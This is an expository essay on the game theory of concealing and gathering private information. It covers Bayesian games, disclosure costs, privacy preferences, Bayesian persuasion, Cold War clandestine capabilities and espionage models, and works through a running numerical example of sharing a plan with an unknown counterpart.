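# Hiding information and gathering it when the other players are unknown

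## Private information, beliefs and the basic trade-off

In game theory, private information is anything relevant to the game that one player knows and the others do not. For example, the owner of a used car knows about faults that the buyer does not, and a government knows how long it is prepared to fight while its enemy has to guess. Game theorists call these situations games with incomplete information. A player in such a game usually wants to learn about the others and keep its own position private. These aims conflict because a player's questions, tests, offers and actions all reveal something about that player.

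Negotiators often face this conflict. If they reveal their priorities, the two sides can find trades that benefit both, but the other side can also use the information to push for more. In two experiments, reported in *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations*, Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues (1999) found that negotiators who revealed their preferences did worse as a result. Experienced negotiators also did much better than novices, especially when one side's gain was the other's loss and the incentives were large. Advice to practitioners, such as the Program on Negotiation's *When Not to Show Your Hand in Negotiations*, is similar: sharing details about one's needs and limits helps both sides find trade-offs but invites exploitation if done too early or too fully.

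*Rationalist explanations for war* traces some wars to a similar cause. Under very broad conditions, there is a settlement that two rational states would both prefer to fighting. They may still fail to reach it because each has private information about its capabilities and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it.

### A plan and a stranger

Suppose one player, the holder, has a plan for a joint project and meets a counterpart whose abilities and aims she does not know. He may be a partner, who would make the project succeed, or an exploiter, who would use the plan for himself. If she shares the plan with a partner, each gains 10. If she shares it with an exploiter, she loses 6 and he gains 6. If she keeps silent, both get 0. She puts the chance that he is a partner at 0.3.

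Sharing at once is then worth

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 6 = 3 − 4.2 = −1.2

to her, and silence is better. If p stands for the chance of a partner, sharing pays only when 10p is greater than 6(1 − p), that is, when p exceeds 6/16, or 0.375. In general the threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and the possible gain. A more valuable project therefore justifies more risk: if a partner brought her 14 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to exactly 0.3.

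The sociologist James Coleman based his classic model of trust (1990) on this comparison of expected gain with expected loss. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* applies the model to people who recruit others into network marketing. The recruiters use stories to change what a recruit expects to gain and lose, for instance by presenting the downside of drawing in friends and family as a benefit, until joining looks rational to the recruit. The holder's 10, 6 and 0.3 are beliefs too, and an exploiter has good reason to manipulate them.

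### What the holder does not know

Game theorists call everything a player privately knows about its abilities, aims and circumstances that bears on the game the player's type. The term goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, whose *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) listed the ways players can lack information. They may not know what outcome a set of actions will produce, what they or the others want from the possible outcomes, or which actions each player can take.

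He then showed that all of these reduce to ignorance about payoffs. If a player cannot take some action, the analyst can treat the action as available but give it a payoff so low that the player would never choose it. For example, an army may not know how many firearms the enemy has. Its commanders can describe this as not knowing how much damage the enemy would do by firing half its weapons, or as not knowing whether the enemy can fire a given number at all, and the analysis is the same. By this reasoning, it makes no difference to the holder whether a counterpart ruins her deliberately or through carelessness, provided her loss is the same. For simplicity, the running case has only two types, so it leaves out, for example, a well-meaning counterpart who lacks the skill to finish the project.

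What the counterpart already knows about the holder of private information can by itself change the result. Feinberg and Skrzypacz (2005), in *Uncertainty about Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining*, studied a seller who makes repeated offers to a buyer. Only the buyer knows what the object is worth to him, and only the seller knows what she believes about that value. If the buyer thinks the seller might know his value, agreement can come late even when she makes offers in quick succession, and in one class of equilibria delay is certain.

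### Updating a belief

The probabilities that a player gives to the possible types before seeing some evidence are its prior, and the probabilities afterwards are its posterior. Bayes' rule connects them. Suppose the holder hears from someone who once worked with the counterpart that he kept an earlier secret. Suppose also that 80% of partners would have kept it, and 40% of exploiters, some of whom are waiting for a bigger prize. Partners with a good report then make up 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of all counterparts, and exploiters with a good report make up 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The posterior chance that this counterpart is a partner is

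0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28) ≈ 0.46

which is above the threshold, and sharing is now worth about 1.4. Had she heard that he betrayed the secret, the same arithmetic would have taken her down to 0.125.

The posterior depends on the prior and on the ratio between the two likelihoods, here 0.8 to 0.4, or 2. To get from 0.3 to 0.375, the holder needs a ratio of only 1.4. Fairly weak evidence is enough, but partners must produce it more often than exploiters do. If a counterpart just says that he is trustworthy, the ratio is 1, because anyone can easily say so and both types would. The chance that he is a partner therefore stays at 0.3. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk when nobody can check them.

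### From a stranger to a game

Bayes' rule is enough when a player with private information is uncertain about a fact such as tomorrow's weather. Uncertainty about another player is harder to handle, because what he does depends on what he believes about her. She needs a belief about his payoffs, a belief about his belief about her payoffs, a belief about what he thinks she believes about his payoffs, and so on without end. Harsanyi thought this regress was the basic reason the theory of games with incomplete information had made so little progress.

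Harsanyi modelled players' uncertainty about one another as a lottery held before the game begins. The lottery assigns each player a type from a population of possible types. All the players know the odds, but each sees only its own draw. Not knowing another player's type is then like not having seen an earlier move, and game theorists already had methods for games in which players miss some of the earlier moves. The result is a Bayesian game, which an analyst specifies by listing the players, their possible actions and types, the payoffs for every combination of actions and types, and the prior odds over the types.

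Harsanyi's example was a price war between two firms, neither of which knows the other's costs or financial resources. His lottery determines each firm's costs and resources and how much each learns about its rival. What a firm knows is therefore part of its type, and it can calculate any belief about beliefs from the lottery's odds. In the running case, the lottery produces a partner three times in ten. If the holder's plan may be either brilliant or worthless, she also has types, and the counterpart has a prior over them.

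In *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, Mertens and Zamir (1985) built a formal model of players' infinite hierarchies of beliefs and proved that these hierarchies can be represented as a Bayesian game. They also proved that a game with a finite number of possible states can approximate any such game.

The assumption that everyone's beliefs come from a single lottery whose odds everyone knows is more doubtful. Harsanyi saw that real beliefs may not meet this condition, in which case no equivalent game of his kind exists. He credited Reinhard Selten with a variant that still works in that case, in which every possible type counts as a separate player. The assumption is a strong one for strangers, because the holder's 0.3 may rest on bad experiences that the counterpart has never heard of, and he may think she is more trusting than she is.

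### Equilibrium with beliefs

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. In a Bayesian game, a strategy must specify what each type of a player would do. When players move in turn, their beliefs also matter, because later movers draw conclusions from what earlier movers did. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, therefore required every decision to be optimal for the rest of the game, so the analyst must specify what players believe at every point, including points that play should never reach.

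Most applied work uses a slightly looser concept, perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, defines it as a set of strategies and a set of beliefs. At each point in the game, the strategies must be best replies given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the priors by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

In Rasmusen's example, a university knows that 90% of possible applicants hate economics and 10% love it, but cannot tell them apart. If it admits a lover, both sides gain 20, and if it admits a hater, both lose 10. A rejected applicant loses 1 for applying, and the university gets 0. In one equilibrium, only the lovers apply and the university admits whoever applies. This is a separating equilibrium, because the two types act differently and so reveal which type they are. In another equilibrium, nobody applies because the university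 would reject anyone who did, since a randomly chosen applicant is worth 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 20 = −7 to it. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which all types act alike and the university learns nothing about them.

The pooling equilibrium depends on what the university would believe about an applicant when nobody is supposed to apply. Bayes' rule doesn't determine this belief, because applications have probability zero in this equilibrium. If the university treats the application as a random mistake, it still believes there is a 90% chance that the applicant is a hater, and it rejects. However, a hater would lose by applying whatever the university believed, and Cho and Kreps proposed in 1987 that in such a case the university should rule haters out. It would then admit the applicant, and the pooling equilibrium would no longer hold.

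The holder is worse off than this university, because exploiters want to see the plan, while haters do not want to be admitted. Suppose she offers to show the plan to anyone who asks, hoping that only partners will. An exploiter gains 6 by asking, so he asks too, and her estimate stays at 0.3. Rasmusen's game about a firm that may enter a rival's market is a closer match. The rival would like to fight weak entrants and share the market with strong ones. There is no equilibrium in which only strong firms enter, because the rival would then share with every entrant and weak firms would enter too. If free requests are her only evidence, the holder keeps silent, and three times in ten she and a real partner each miss a gain of 10.

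Theorists still disagree about how tightly to restrict beliefs after a surprising move. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, complains that many applied papers impose Bayes' rule "where applicable" without explaining what that means. In his example, one player chooses how to test a fact that neither player knows, and the other sees the test and its result before acting. Under a loose definition, there is an equilibrium in which the tester always picks the most revealing test, because the other player would take any other choice as proof that the fact is unfavourable. But the tester does not know the fact, so her choice cannot reveal anything about it. Watson proposes a consistency condition that excludes such beliefs. This restriction seems right for the running case too. When the holder does something unexpected, the counterpart may learn about her plan or her trust in him,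 but he should learn nothing about facts she does not know.

### Statements, actions and questions

The holder can reveal private information by describing the plan or part of it, and she controls this channel best because she chooses the words. Her actions can also reveal it. Rasmusen notes that a player's early moves may convey private information to those who move later, and the player need not intend this. For example, if the holder rents a cold store, anyone watching can guess that her project involves something perishable.

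She can also give herself away by asking a question. If she asks the counterpart how much refrigerated transport he could arrange, then even before he answers he learns roughly what he would have learned from the rented store. Researchers on negotiation treat telling and asking as separate methods of exchanging information. Thompson's *Information exchange in negotiation*, for example, reports an experiment in which one member of each bargaining pair was told either to provide information or to seek it. For a player with a secret the two overlap, because a precise question also reveals a good deal.

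To raise the chance that she is facing a partner from 0.3 to above 0.375, the holder needs evidence that partners produce more than 1.4 times as often as exploiters. She will rarely get it without some action by either side. She might wait for the counterpart to do something that an exploiter would not find worthwhile, which is signalling, or she might set him a test, which is screening. The more closely a test fits the project, the more it reveals about her plan, so it is unclear whether she can get enough evidence without giving the plan away.

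## Estimating what a disclosure costs

In the running case, the 6 that the holder could lose covered everything an exploiter might do with her plan. Someone in her position has to estimate that loss from its parts, which depend on who receives the information and what they can do with it.

### How disclosure does harm

The simplest harm from disclosure is a worse price. The Program on Negotiation warns that in a hot housing market, a seller with several offers may exploit the buyer who seems most attached to the house. Another harm is copying, as when the exploiter copies the holder's plan. Copying can do harm for longer, because a seller can use a buyer's eagerness only until the sale, while a rival who has understood an idea keeps it.

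Disclosure can also prompt an opponent to develop a countermeasure. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines, and it kept this secret because the Soviets could respond, for example by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States took years to regain part of this ability (Green and Long, *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, 2017).

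Disclosing information can make its owner a target. Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s partly because he feared for his personal security, according to War on the Rocks' *The Blessings of Secrecy*. Iraq's enemies could also have learned from open inspections where to strike in a war.

Finally, the receiver may pass the information on. The Program on Negotiation gives the example of a buyer tempted to reveal one supplier's bottom line to another to gain leverage. The first supplier may then lose the next contract to its rival, even if it judged the buyer's intentions towards it correctly.

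This last risk applies even to good counterparts. Suppose one partner in five lets the holder's plan slip to somebody who exploits it, and she loses 6 as a result. Sharing with a partner is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 8.8 to her on average instead of 10. The chance that her counterpart is a partner must now be at least 6/14.8, or about 0.41, for sharing to be worthwhile, up from 0.375. The good report that raised her estimate to 0.46 would still justify sharing, but by a smaller margin.

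People can reveal more than they intend. For example, a state may want to prove that it is keeping an arms agreement. *Dual Use Deception* argues that if the technology in question is closely integrated with the rest of the state's military, the proof could expose other capabilities too. The harm from disclosing one fact therefore includes the harm from whatever else the receiver can infer from it.

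### The dislike of being known

Some people would rather keep a fact private even if nobody could use it against them. Economists call this an intrinsic preference for privacy. An instrumental preference is the wish to avoid losses from how the receiver uses the information. In this framework, a person shares a fact only if the payment for it exceeds those losses and the dislike of sharing combined. If the holder disliked showing her unfinished plan as much as losing 1, she would need a 7/16 chance of a partner, or about 0.44.

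Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, measured the two parts separately. Participants first filled in a market research survey that included personal questions. Lin then asked whether they would share each answer with a fictitious smartwatch maker for better odds in a gift-card lottery. In one group, each shared answer raised the chance of winning by one percentage point, regardless of its content. In the other, the odds also depended on whether the answers suggested a high income or a plan to buy a digital device. The first group's choices measure the intrinsic preference, and the difference between the groups measures the instrumental one.

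After cleaning, the data covered 2,583 people. The average price they required for the intrinsic part ranged from $0.14 for their gender to $2.37 for information about their children. The average for a whole demographic profile was $10.34, but a firm would have to offer $29.72 for 97.5% of people to accept. These figures may be too low for the wider population, because members of survey panels are probably more willing than most to answer personal questions.

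To estimate the instrumental part, people need to predict what the receiver will do. In the second group, appearing one step wealthier or keener to buy raised the chance of winning by 2 percentage points. Lin estimates that participants believed the increase was 2.12 points for income and 1.94 for purchase plans, and she concludes that their beliefs were right on average. However, the 95% intervals run from about 0.1 to 4 and from about 0.4 to 3.8, so the evidence is weak. Prediction was also easy in this setting, because participants were given a plain explanation of how the firm would use the data, and the firm used it for one purpose and did not pass it on. The holder's counterpart gives her no such explanation.

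People may hide information because they would gain little by sharing it or because they dislike sharing it, and it is hard to tell which. Wealthier participants had more to gain from sharing their income, but they also disliked sharing it more. These effects roughly cancelled out, and the average of the shared incomes did not differ significantly from the true average. An observer would therefore have been wrong to assume that those who kept quiet were poor.

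The holder can reduce the instrumental part of the cost by choosing a receiver who has little use for the information, or by limiting what he may do with it, but neither step changes how much she dislikes being known.

### Friends, enemies and strangers

Disclosure can also help, because some people will like what they learn. The economist Robin Hanson set out a short argument about when to take this chance. Hanson (2004), in *Be open to enemies and potential friends*, starts from five assumptions:

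1. People form an opinion of you from what they believe you are like.
2. Tastes differ, and you can't tell in advance how a given person will react to what he learns.
3. There is one threshold for becoming a friend and another for becoming an enemy. Which side of them you are on matters more than the distance.
4. You have some control over how much you reveal.
5. A stranger's first opinion of you is middling and falls between the two thresholds.

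As you reveal more about yourself, strangers' opinions of you spread out, some rising towards friendship and others falling towards enmity. It therefore makes sense to be open with potential friends, who may cross the threshold into friendship, and guarded with potential enemies, who may cross the threshold into enmity. Once someone is a confirmed friend, revealing more can only lose him, so it makes sense to stop, but revealing more to a confirmed enemy may win him back. Hanson suggests that this may explain why the young are open with acquaintances, and why older people with settled marriages and careers conform more.

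To test the argument with numbers, suppose a stranger estimates the probability that he would like a newcomer if he knew her fully. His estimate starts at 0.5. If it reaches 0.7, he becomes her friend and she gains 1. If it falls below 0.3, he becomes her enemy and she loses 1. Otherwise, she gets 0.

If she hides everything, the estimate stays at 0.5 and she gets 0. If she reveals everything, the estimate goes to 1 or 0 with equal odds, and she again gets 0 on average. Suppose instead that she mentions only one of her interests, and that 70% of the people who would like her react well to it, as do 30% of those who would not. By Bayes' rule, a good reaction moves the estimate to 0.7 and a bad one moves it to 0.3. She gains a friend half the time and loses nothing the other half, so the disclosure is worth 0.5.

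This result depends on how much she reveals. If the news were slightly more telling and moved his estimate to 0.71 or 0.29, the bad reaction would make him an enemy and the average would drop back to 0. His estimate can safely move further in the good direction. A disclosure that moves it to 0.8 with a chance of 0.4, and to 0.3 otherwise, is still worth 0.4. Hanson's advice to be open with potential friends therefore holds for disclosures whose bad outcomes are mild. A person who cannot control how badly a fact will be taken may do at least as well by hiding it.

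A confirmed friend at 0.8 is already worth 1. If she reveals everything, she has a 0.8 chance of keeping him and otherwise makes an enemy, for an average of 0.6. A milder disclosure that moves him to 0.9 or 0.6 keeps him two times in three, for an average of about 0.67. No disclosure can average more than 1, so she does best by hiding.

Hanson adds that the situation gets more complicated when people can choose what information to pass on to others. Suppose the newcomer's friend at 0.8 hears about her interest from the stranger and gives the news the same weight. There is a 0.38 chance that it lowers his estimate to about 0.63, which is below the threshold. Her expected loss of 0.38 cancels most of the 0.5 she gained from the stranger. If two such friends hear, she would have done better to say nothing.

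### The general rule

Hanson's argument is a special case of a problem that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow solved in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their leading example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially believes there is a 0.3 chance that the defendant is guilty and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses an investigation and must report its full outcome.

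With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With one that reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The evidence then points to guilt for the 30% of defendants who are guilty and for another 0.7 × 3/7 = 30% who are innocent. Each of these defendants has a 0.5 chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts in 60% of cases even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

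Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's possible later beliefs average to her prior, and this is the only limit it places on the prosecutor. The best disclosure can therefore be found from a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. A disclosure with two possible outcomes corresponds to two points on this graph, and its expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line that joins them. The highest expected payoff from any disclosure is the height, at the prior, of the concave envelope, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. If the envelope touches the graph at the prior, the sender can do no better than disclose nothing.

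In the friend-and-enemy example, the envelope rises in a straight line from −1 at an estimate of 0 to 0 at an estimate of 0.3, then in another straight line to 1 at an estimate of 0.7, and stays at 1 for higher estimates. The table compares its height with the two simple policies.

| Starting estimate | Hide everything | Reveal everything | Best disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (confirmed enemy) | −1 | −0.6 | −0.33 |
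| 0.3 (nearly an enemy) | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 (stranger) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 (confirmed friend) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

All four rows are consistent with Hanson's advice. With these payoffs, revealing everything is never the best policy, even towards an enemy, because a partial disclosure can bring him up to 0.3 two times in three.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender should disclose nothing if the payoff is concave in the receiver's belief, meaning that a worse opinion lowers the payoff more than an equally better one raises it. If the payoff is convex, the sender should disclose everything. For example, a job applicant competing with hundreds of others has a convex payoff, because she would be rejected by default and loses little if the employer thinks even less of her. If the payoff is linear, disclosure makes no difference on average, which is why Hanson needs the thresholds in his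 third assumption. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) extended the method to cases where more informative signals cost more to produce.

The method assumes that the sender fixes the disclosure rule in advance, that the receiver knows the rule and believes it, and that the sender cannot distort or conceal the outcome. These assumptions are demanding because once the newcomer sees a bad reaction coming, she would rather show the stranger something else. If he knows that she can do this, he learns nothing from a good impression, his estimate stays at 0.5, and her gain of 0.5 disappears.

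Real institutions sometimes do commit in advance to what they will disclose. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, points out that American prosecutors must by law hand over evidence that favours the accused, and that schools publish grading policies before employers see the grades. Reputation can also hold a sender to a policy if the sender meets many receivers in turn. He also describes a model of police patrols in which 30 officers, each watching one mile, cover 100 miles of road, and drivers slow down wherever the chance of an officer is at least a half. Patrolling all 100 miles at random deters nobody, and patrolling the same 30 miles every day protects only those 30. Patrolling at random within a known stretch of 60 miles protects all 60, provided that drivers can learn the pattern and the police keep to it.

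An individual who already knows the truth also faces the problem that her choice of rule may itself be evidence. Kamenica notes that a school that has already seen its students' abilities avoids this problem if it has so many students that everyone knows the overall distribution. Hanson's newcomer partly avoids it because she knows her own features but not whether the stranger will like them. Someone who knows her plan is worthless can't avoid it in either way, so her choice of rule may reveal what she knows.

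States may be able to create the commitment deliberately. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a defender that does not yet know how much it will value a disputed territory. The defender commits to a rule that sets which costly actions, such as mobilising troops, it will take depending on how resolved it turns out to be. It remains free to fight or back down. Without such a rule, an action must be costly enough to stop an irresolute state from copying it. The rule lets the defender use the least costly actions that can be told apart. If the defender is likely enough to be resolved, it should even have the irresolute type take the costly action and the resolved type do nothing. The paper suggests binding the state through laws or automated systems, and cites the American DEFCON alert levels as a partial precedent. How well this works depends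 on how hard it is for a government to override its own law or system in a crisis, when it would most want to.

### Secret weapons

In these models, a disclosure changes what the receiver believes but not the fact disclosed. But some secrets lose their value when others learn them. A new tank still works after the enemy hears about it, while a technique for disabling missiles through a software flaw may stop working once the enemy repairs the flaw. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long call capabilities that depend on secrecy in this way clandestine capabilities, and describe the dilemma they create. A hidden capability deters nobody, and an enemy is unlikely to believe a bare claim to have one. A demonstration is convincing, but it helps the enemy develop a countermeasure.

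In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) argue that revealing secret military capabilities can be worthwhile during long peacetime competition, because political gains count for more when no battle is close. Most scholars had concluded that states have little reason to reveal them. Green and Long add that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could replace it with something similar and if it doubts that the adversary can respond effectively.

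Two cases from the 1980s illustrate how widely the damage from a disclosure can vary. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet command and control. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, and the Americans kept it secret. But after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, exposing Soviet lies about the incident. The ability to intercept low-level voice traffic was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

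A state may also be able to reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft by letting the Soviets learn that the technology was real while feeding them false technical details. In a 1988 assessment, the CIA found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. *Assessing the Applicability of Natural Language Processing to Traditional Social Science Methodology* (2025) summarises a separate book chapter in which Green and Long credit late Cold War successes to a mixture of demonstrations, selective leaks, counter-intelligence and public statements.

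The main evidence in *Conceal or Reveal* is a long study of American efforts to find Soviet missile submarines, which Polmar and Moore, in *Cold War Strategic ASW*, call the greatest naval threat to the United States in that period. Green and Long find that the two conditions predicted what the Americans revealed and concealed. The conditions may not carry over to a less familiar opponent, because this was one long rivalry between two states that studied each other closely. Parts of the stealth and CANOPY WING stories also rest on allegations.

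Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects to Green and Long's argument that concealing and revealing are strict alternatives, since a state can advertise what it can do and withhold the technical data. Green and Long had made much the same point about stealth in 2017. Holmes also argues that they overlook a drawback of secrecy, because crews who cannot practise with a weapon in realistic conditions may use it badly, and he wants them to apply their ideas to present-day submarines. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discuss the risk of technological diffusion in an exchange that includes Green and Long. The two conditions leave out this risk because both concern a single adversary, and a state that tolerates one rival's learning about a technology may still not want it to spread to others.

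It is also unclear whether the argument applies only in peacetime. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen gives three reasons a state might reveal secret capabilities during a crisis: to substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. But preliminary results from cyber wargames in *Wargames as Data* (2023) suggest that players may be less likely to make a threat if it could reveal something about the capability behind it.

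*Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) proposes a fuller list of questions for American planners: how much the rival cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy will react, how quickly and at what expense it could respond, and how soon the United States could take the next step. Mahnken adds that a countermeasure can sometimes benefit the state that made the disclosure. A state might reveal a technological dead end so that a rival spends money defending against it.

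### Signs that the estimate was wrong

The original estimate of a disclosure's cost was too low if the receiver adapts sooner than expected or if people who should not have had the information act on it. For example, a supplier whose lowest acceptable price has leaked might find a rival offering a price just below it. Either sign could have another cause, such as the rival's own research, so it helps to write down the expected reactions before disclosing anything.

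An estimate that was too high is harder to notice than one that was too low, because the expected harm doesn't appear. The absence of visible harm may also mean that the other side is hiding its response. In 1988 the CIA concluded only that it had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure to stealth, and by then the United States had been misleading Soviet intelligence for years with the same kind of partial information.

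Secrecy can also do more harm than expected. Mahnken warns that a rival who doesn't know about a capability may become overconfident and even use force. Growing suspicion is another sign of this harm. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors may have protected Saddam Hussein from some attacks, but it also made the United States more suspicious and strengthened the case for overthrowing him.

Sometimes the facts change after the disclosure. The Program on Negotiation gives the example of injured plaintiffs who describe their current condition to settle early, and whose worse, longer-term injuries emerge later. Their description is accurate, but they estimate the cost of disclosing it as if their condition will stay the same.

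## Estimating what learning about the others is worth

The holder also needs to know how much it would help to learn more about her counterpart before she decides. New information is useful to her only if it might change what she does. Decision theorists therefore measure its value by comparing the expected payoff from deciding after learning something with the expected payoff from deciding now:

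value of information = Σ P(s) × max E[payoff | s] − max E[payoff]

Here s is a result she might get, and P(s) is its probability. Each "max" means she picks the best action given what she knows at that point.

In the running case the second term is 0, because her best choice now is to stay silent. If she knew his type for certain, she would share with a partner and stay silent with an exploiter. That knowledge is therefore worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, and she should never give up more than that for any information about his type.

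Most evidence is less reliable. Suppose a free report passes every partner and catches half of the exploiters. If she shares with everyone who passes, she gains on average

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 6 = 3 − 2.1 = 0.9

A report that caught only a quarter of the exploiters would be useless. Acting on it would give her 3 − 3.15 = −0.15, so she would keep silent whatever the result. A report that passes every partner is useful only if it catches more than two in seven exploiters.

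Two reports can be valuable together even if each is worthless alone, so a holder who values them one at a time would buy neither. If two of the weak reports catch exploiters independently, together they catch about 44% of them, and the pair is worth 0.64.

The value also depends on how unsure she is. When the probability p that he is a partner is below 0.375, she would otherwise keep silent, and perfect identification is worth 10p. When p is higher, she would otherwise share, so identification only saves her from exploiters and is worth 6(1 − p). It is worth most, 3.75, at the threshold, and only 0.6 if she is 90% sure that he is a partner. These figures don't subtract any losses from gathering the information, such as what her enquiries reveal about the plan.

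### Free information and the lone decision maker

Someone who decides alone never loses by getting free information, because she can ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result for comparing two sources of information. If someone could produce the second source by randomly scrambling the first, without knowing the truth, then every decision maker does at least as well with the first, whatever her payoffs are. If the second source can't be produced this way, at least one decision maker would do better with it.

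For example, the former colleague in the running case gives a good report on 80% of partners and 40% of exploiters. Anyone could reproduce these odds from a report that passes every partner and half of the exploiters, by changing one pass in five to a fail at random. The colleague's report is therefore worse for everybody. It is worth 0.24 × 10 − 0.28 × 6 = 0.72 to the holder, while the other report is worth 0.9.

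Blackwell's argument assumes that nothing else changes when she learns something. This is true of the running case so far, because the counterpart does nothing until he sees the plan. If he could respond to what he thinks she knows, ignoring the information might not restore her old position, since he could not tell that she was ignoring it.

### A forecast that destroys insurance

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that a whole community can be better off without a piece of news. If its members dislike risk and have not yet traded with one another, they would pay an outsider not to tell them which possible future will occur.

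Suppose, for example, that two farmers each have a crop worth 100, and a storm will destroy one of the two crops, with equal odds. Each farmer's utility is the square root of his wealth, so a loss hurts him more than an equal gain helps. If they agree before the storm to share the surviving crop, each is sure of 50 and a utility of √50, or about 7.07. But if a forecaster announces whose crop the storm will hit before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. One farmer then has a utility of 10 and the other 0, so before the announcement each expects 5. A certain 25 would also give a utility of 5, so each farmer would give up as much as half of his insured 50 to prevent the announcement.

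The forecast does no harm if the farmers sign their agreement before they hear it. Hirshleifer thought this order more realistic, because people trade all the time. A forecast can also be useful if people can act on it. If the unlucky farmer could save more than about 17 by harvesting part of his crop early, the forecast would be better than the insurance.

Information can be worth more to someone who gets it privately than when everybody gets it. In Hirshleifer's main example, people own claims to corn that will be delivered next year, 200 units if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad. Someone who secretly learns that conditions will be good can sell his worthless bad-year claims and buy 133 more units of good-year corn. The chance to learn the outcome privately raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everybody learns it, prices adjust, nobody's consumption changes, and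 average utility stays at 9.54. The private gain therefore comes entirely from the other traders. It also depends on Hirshleifer's assumption that one person's trades are too small to move prices, so the others never react to what he knows.

### The advantage of a broken receiver

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes two people who parachute into unfamiliar country and must find each other quickly to be rescued. Each has a map and knows the other has one, but they cannot talk. Schelling tried such puzzles on an informal sample of people, who often coordinated. On one map, seven out of eight chose to meet at the bridge.

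He then supposed that the parachutists dislike walking, so each would prefer a meeting place close by. In one version, the first parachutist knew where the second was, the second had no idea where the first was, and each knew how much the other knew. Most people in the second role stayed put, and nearly all in the first role walked the whole way. Suppose that rescue is worth 10 to each and that walking the whole distance between them subtracts 4. If both knew both positions, they might meet halfway and get 8 each. If only one knows, the one who knows gets 6 and the other gets 10.

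Schelling adds that it may be better still to have a radio that can send but not receive. Its owner announces where he is, says he cannot hear replies, and waits. The other parachutist cannot bargain with him. She may suspect he is lying about the receiver, but she cannot check, and waiting delays her own rescue too.

The ignorant parachutist would lose nothing if he secretly found out where the other one was, because he could still sit and wait. He would lose only if she learned of this and waited for him to do his share of the walking.

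### Spying that the target expects

The same thing can happen to a spy. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market, and the monopolist can expand its capacity to make entry unprofitable. The table gives the monopolist's payoff first.

| | Firm enters | Firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist expands | 1, −1 | 4, 0 |
| Monopolist does not expand | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |

Expanding lowers the monopolist's payoff by 1 whatever the firm does. If the firm cannot see the monopolist's decision, the monopolist does not expand, the firm enters, and both get 2. If the firm has a perfect spy and the monopolist knows it, expanding keeps the firm out, so the monopolist expands and gets 4, and the firm gets 0. If the monopolist does not suspect the spy, both still get 2.

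Tauman and Barrachina (2012), in *Industrial Espionage with a Noisy Intelligence*, found this pattern in a model where the spy can make mistakes. If both firms know how accurate the spy is, the monopolist gains most from a perfect spy, while the entrant that employs the spy prefers a less accurate one. If only the entrant knows, the result reverses. In *Entry and espionage with noisy signals*, where the monopolist can add capacity, an entrant known to have a fairly good spy is also worse off.

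Such cases are not rare. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, show that in any game where moving first is an advantage, seeing the first move hurts the second player. They also prove that almost any game can be altered slightly so that more information makes a player worse off, unless the allowed alterations are restricted.

In *Games with espionage*, Solan and Yariv (2004) added the price of spying. In their model, one player can buy unreliable information about what the other has decided to do, and the other knows this. In games with two actions each, the price determines whether the player spies, but not how much information he buys. He then acts on the information as if it were certain. They also studied a chain store that wants rivals to believe it will fight any newcomer, although sharing the market is more profitable once one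 has arrived. A rival spies only if the store would gain by committing first. In an earlier version, Solan and Yariv (1998) found that when spying is cheap, some stores fight and others share. Both kinds must remain, because a rival that knew what every store would do would have no reason to pay a spy.

A target that expects spying may also make the information less reliable. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a target that sends less truthful messages when it suspects that someone is listening. Each time the spy passes up a chance to act on what it has heard, the target becomes less suspicious and more truthful. Similarly, exploiters who expect the holder to ask their former colleagues about them may take care to keep small secrets. If this cut the share of exploiters that her report catches from a half to a quarter, the report's value would fall from 0.9 to 0.

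### Learning what an opponent wants

*Cognitive Empathy in Conflict Situations* (Gauer and Kuzmics, 2017) models games in which each player can secretly learn the other's preferences for a small cost. It finds that in games of pure conflict, a player should not always do so, however low the cost.

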